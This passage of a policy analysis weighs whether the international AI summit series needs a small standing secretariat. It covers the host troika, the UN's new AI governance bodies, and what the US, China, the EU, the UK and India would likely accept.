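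The Basel Committee is a useful precedent because it shows that an informal body with borrowed staff can publicly track what its members have done. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974, writes standards that have no legal force of their own. It has a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, with many staff on loan from members, and it publishes reports on which members have adopted its standards. But its members have legal power over their banks, and most ministers who attend AI summits have no comparable power over AI developers.

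### How much continuity the hosts already supply

The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA told the Federal Council in 2025 that "a kind of troika" had emerged among the previous, current and next summit hosts. Swiss officials were already in contact with India's organisers at the time. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (January 2026) described the collaboration with India as close.

The papers also suggest that the current host has more say in choosing its successor than one Indian official had claimed. Months after the Federal Council decided it wanted the summit, the departments were still waiting for India's official word. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same session he said Switzerland looked forward to working with the Emirates, Swissinfo reported.

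As co-host in Geneva, the Emirates could help draft the declaration and then take charge of the next one in 2028, which would be a much better handover than France had from South Korea. However, neither the Federal Council's August announcement nor BAKOM's summit page mentions an Emirati role, so co-hosting could mean anything from a shared drafting team to purely ceremonial duties.

Even a troika that worked perfectly would regularly lose institutional memory, because each host belongs to it for only three summits: the one before its own, its own, and the one after.

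| Summit in preparation | Past host | Present host | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2025 | South Korea | France | India |
| New Delhi, 2026 | France | India | Switzerland |
| Geneva, 2027 | India | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates |
| Emirates, 2028 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates | Not announced |

South Korea would have left after Paris, and France after New Delhi. None of the three governments preparing Geneva hosted Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, so no current member is accountable, as a former host, for the safety frameworks or the threshold proposals. Overlapping hosts can follow up on a promise due at the next summit, but a promise that takes three years, or that an intervening host ignores, needs someone who stays longer.

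The arrangement has so far mostly been about who hosts the next summit and when. The Swiss papers describe it in a passage about choosing hosts, and the departments justify the summit mainly by how it would benefit Geneva, Swiss companies and Switzerland's reputation as a mediator.

### What the UN now does

The UN created two bodies of its own by General Assembly resolution in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

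The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and other groups discuss how to cooperate on AI outside the military field. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, according to PCtipp's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti eröffnet Weltgipfel AI for Good*. Rösti said New York had competed with Geneva to host it. New York will host the second in May 2027, a few weeks before the Geneva summit. The governments of one developed and one developing country chair the Dialogue and publish a non-binding summary of what participants said.

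The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write a yearly report, which they present at the Dialogue. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

UN staff in New York support both bodies, with help from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. The AI summit series therefore has a rival with a yearly calendar, nearly every country as a member, and permanent officials. But the General Assembly did not ask either body to check whether governments and companies had kept the promises made at the summits.

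### Would a second staff duplicate it?

People who think a summit secretariat is unnecessary can argue that the diplomatic calendar is already crowded. In one week of July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, AI for Good and a UN forum on the information society. In 2027, the Dialogue will be in May, and the summit and AI for Good will run back-to-back in June. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each event. In a small one, the official who attends all of them would also have to answer letters from the standing team.

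Swiss officials share this concern. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a speech at the New Delhi summit, Schneider (2026), a Swiss ambassador who works on the preparations for Geneva, promised to build on existing processes, such as the Internet Governance Forum, the OECD and UNESCO, and not duplicate them. He said no single institution could deal with AI, just as no single body governs engines. Governments have instead written thousands of rules for different machines, he said, with more international agreement on aircraft than on cars. Rösti has said that it is the UN's task to propose minimal regulation of AI. A government with that view could reasonably ask why summit commitments should not go to the UN as well.

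The case for a forum smaller than the UN starts with the companies, which made their promises at AI summits in texts they negotiated with the host. Companies can speak at the UN, but only governments can join. Seoul's safety frameworks would never have come to a vote in the General Assembly. A dozen governments and the leading developers can also discuss the results of a model test in a way that the UN's 193 member states cannot. The US has also been far more hostile to the UN's work on AI than to the summits.

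This argument fits Bletchley and Seoul better than it fits the more recent summits. Around ninety countries, about half the UN's membership, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Rösti expects companies at the Geneva summit to attend parallel events on the beneficial uses of AI while ministers negotiate. If developers are absent from the negotiations, the summit loses much of its advantage over the UN. Velasco and colleagues' proposal for a separate track on advanced AI would restore that advantage, but Switzerland has not adopted the proposal.

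A second scientific panel would duplicate the UN's, and the Safety Report has already narrowed its scope partly for that reason. Another general debate would add little. A register of summit commitments is different because nobody at the UN keeps one, and it would not regulate anything. The team could also present it at the Global Dialogue each year, so that countries outside the summits could see what participants had promised. The UN might one day take over the register, but the General Assembly would first have to agree, probably over American objections.

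### What five governments might accept

None of the five governments discussed here appears to have taken a public position on a standing team for the summits, but their views on other bodies give some clues.

The US has been the most hostile to international institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the US voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month and still belongs to the network of safety institutes. This suggests it objects more to bodies with authority over AI, especially at the UN, than to practical cooperation. It might tolerate a small record-keeping staff without paying for it.

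China wants lasting institutions, preferably ones it has helped to create. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and China has consistently supported a central role for the UN. It also nominated an expert to the Safety Report's advisory panel, so it can work with a small secretariat in a Western country if the task is narrow. China would probably find it harder to accept a team run from the OECD or a British ministry if the team's job was to record broken promises.

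The EU has signed all four summit declarations and already has permanent staff who receive companies' safety frameworks. Spain's role in the UN negotiations and Finland's role in the September 2026 Call for a new institution suggest that several member states want more international bodies. The EU would probably be most concerned that a summit team might define compliance more loosely than EU law does.

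Britain has been most willing to pay for technical work. It houses the Safety Report's secretariat and coordinates the network of institutes. But it refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it found too little of practical use in it. Andy Burnham is now taking his safety proposals to the G20. Britain would probably support a small team with a clear job, though it may no longer think these summits are the best place for one.

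India has been concerned that rich countries alone would write the rules. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective efforts on governance and standards, and for access to AI in the Global South. India would have little reason to support a team that followed up on thresholds and testing but ignored the initiatives from New Delhi.

The table gives the most likely preferences on this evidence. All of it is inference.

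| Government | Could probably accept | Would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| US | A few record-keepers outside the UN, paid for by hosts | A UN secretariat, or staff who grade American companies |
| China | A team that answers to successive hosts, or UN staff | A team that the OECD or Britain controls |
| EU | Most forms, including a team at the OECD | A team whose standards undercut EU law |
| UK | A small team with a technical task | A large office with a broad agenda |
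| India | A team that covers access to AI as well as safety | A team that serves only the leading AI powers |

A small team in Geneva would fit all five rows if it answered to the hosts, recorded promises from every summit and gave no grades. Governments may accept such a team partly because it would have little power.

### What could happen by June

A formal secretariat by June 2027 is very unlikely. Nobody has offered to fund one, the Swiss government does not want to begin treaty negotiations, and dozens of countries would have to agree on who controls it.

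A standing team needs only a paragraph in the Geneva declaration. There is time to negotiate one, since Britain went from announcing the first summit to an agreed declaration in five months. Ministers could ask the Swiss and Emirati governments to keep a public list of commitments until the 2028 summit and report back to them there. Each host could lend two or three officials, which would need little new money. The team's first job could be to prepare the second version of the Geneva declaration.

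Every government would have a chance to remove a negotiated paragraph. The US might object to the word "monitoring", for example, or China to an institution it had not helped design. Rösti might then choose to drop the paragraph rather than risk the joint declaration he wants. He has acknowledged that the US will not wait for Switzerland's recommendations and then follow them.

The two hosts, Switzerland and the Emirates, could set up the team themselves and announce it alongside the declaration. The summit series has no charter, so no rule requires the other governments' consent. The team would have less standing to demand answers than one with a mandate from ministers, but on risk thresholds, at least, the hosts would be questioning governments that signed the same commitment they did.
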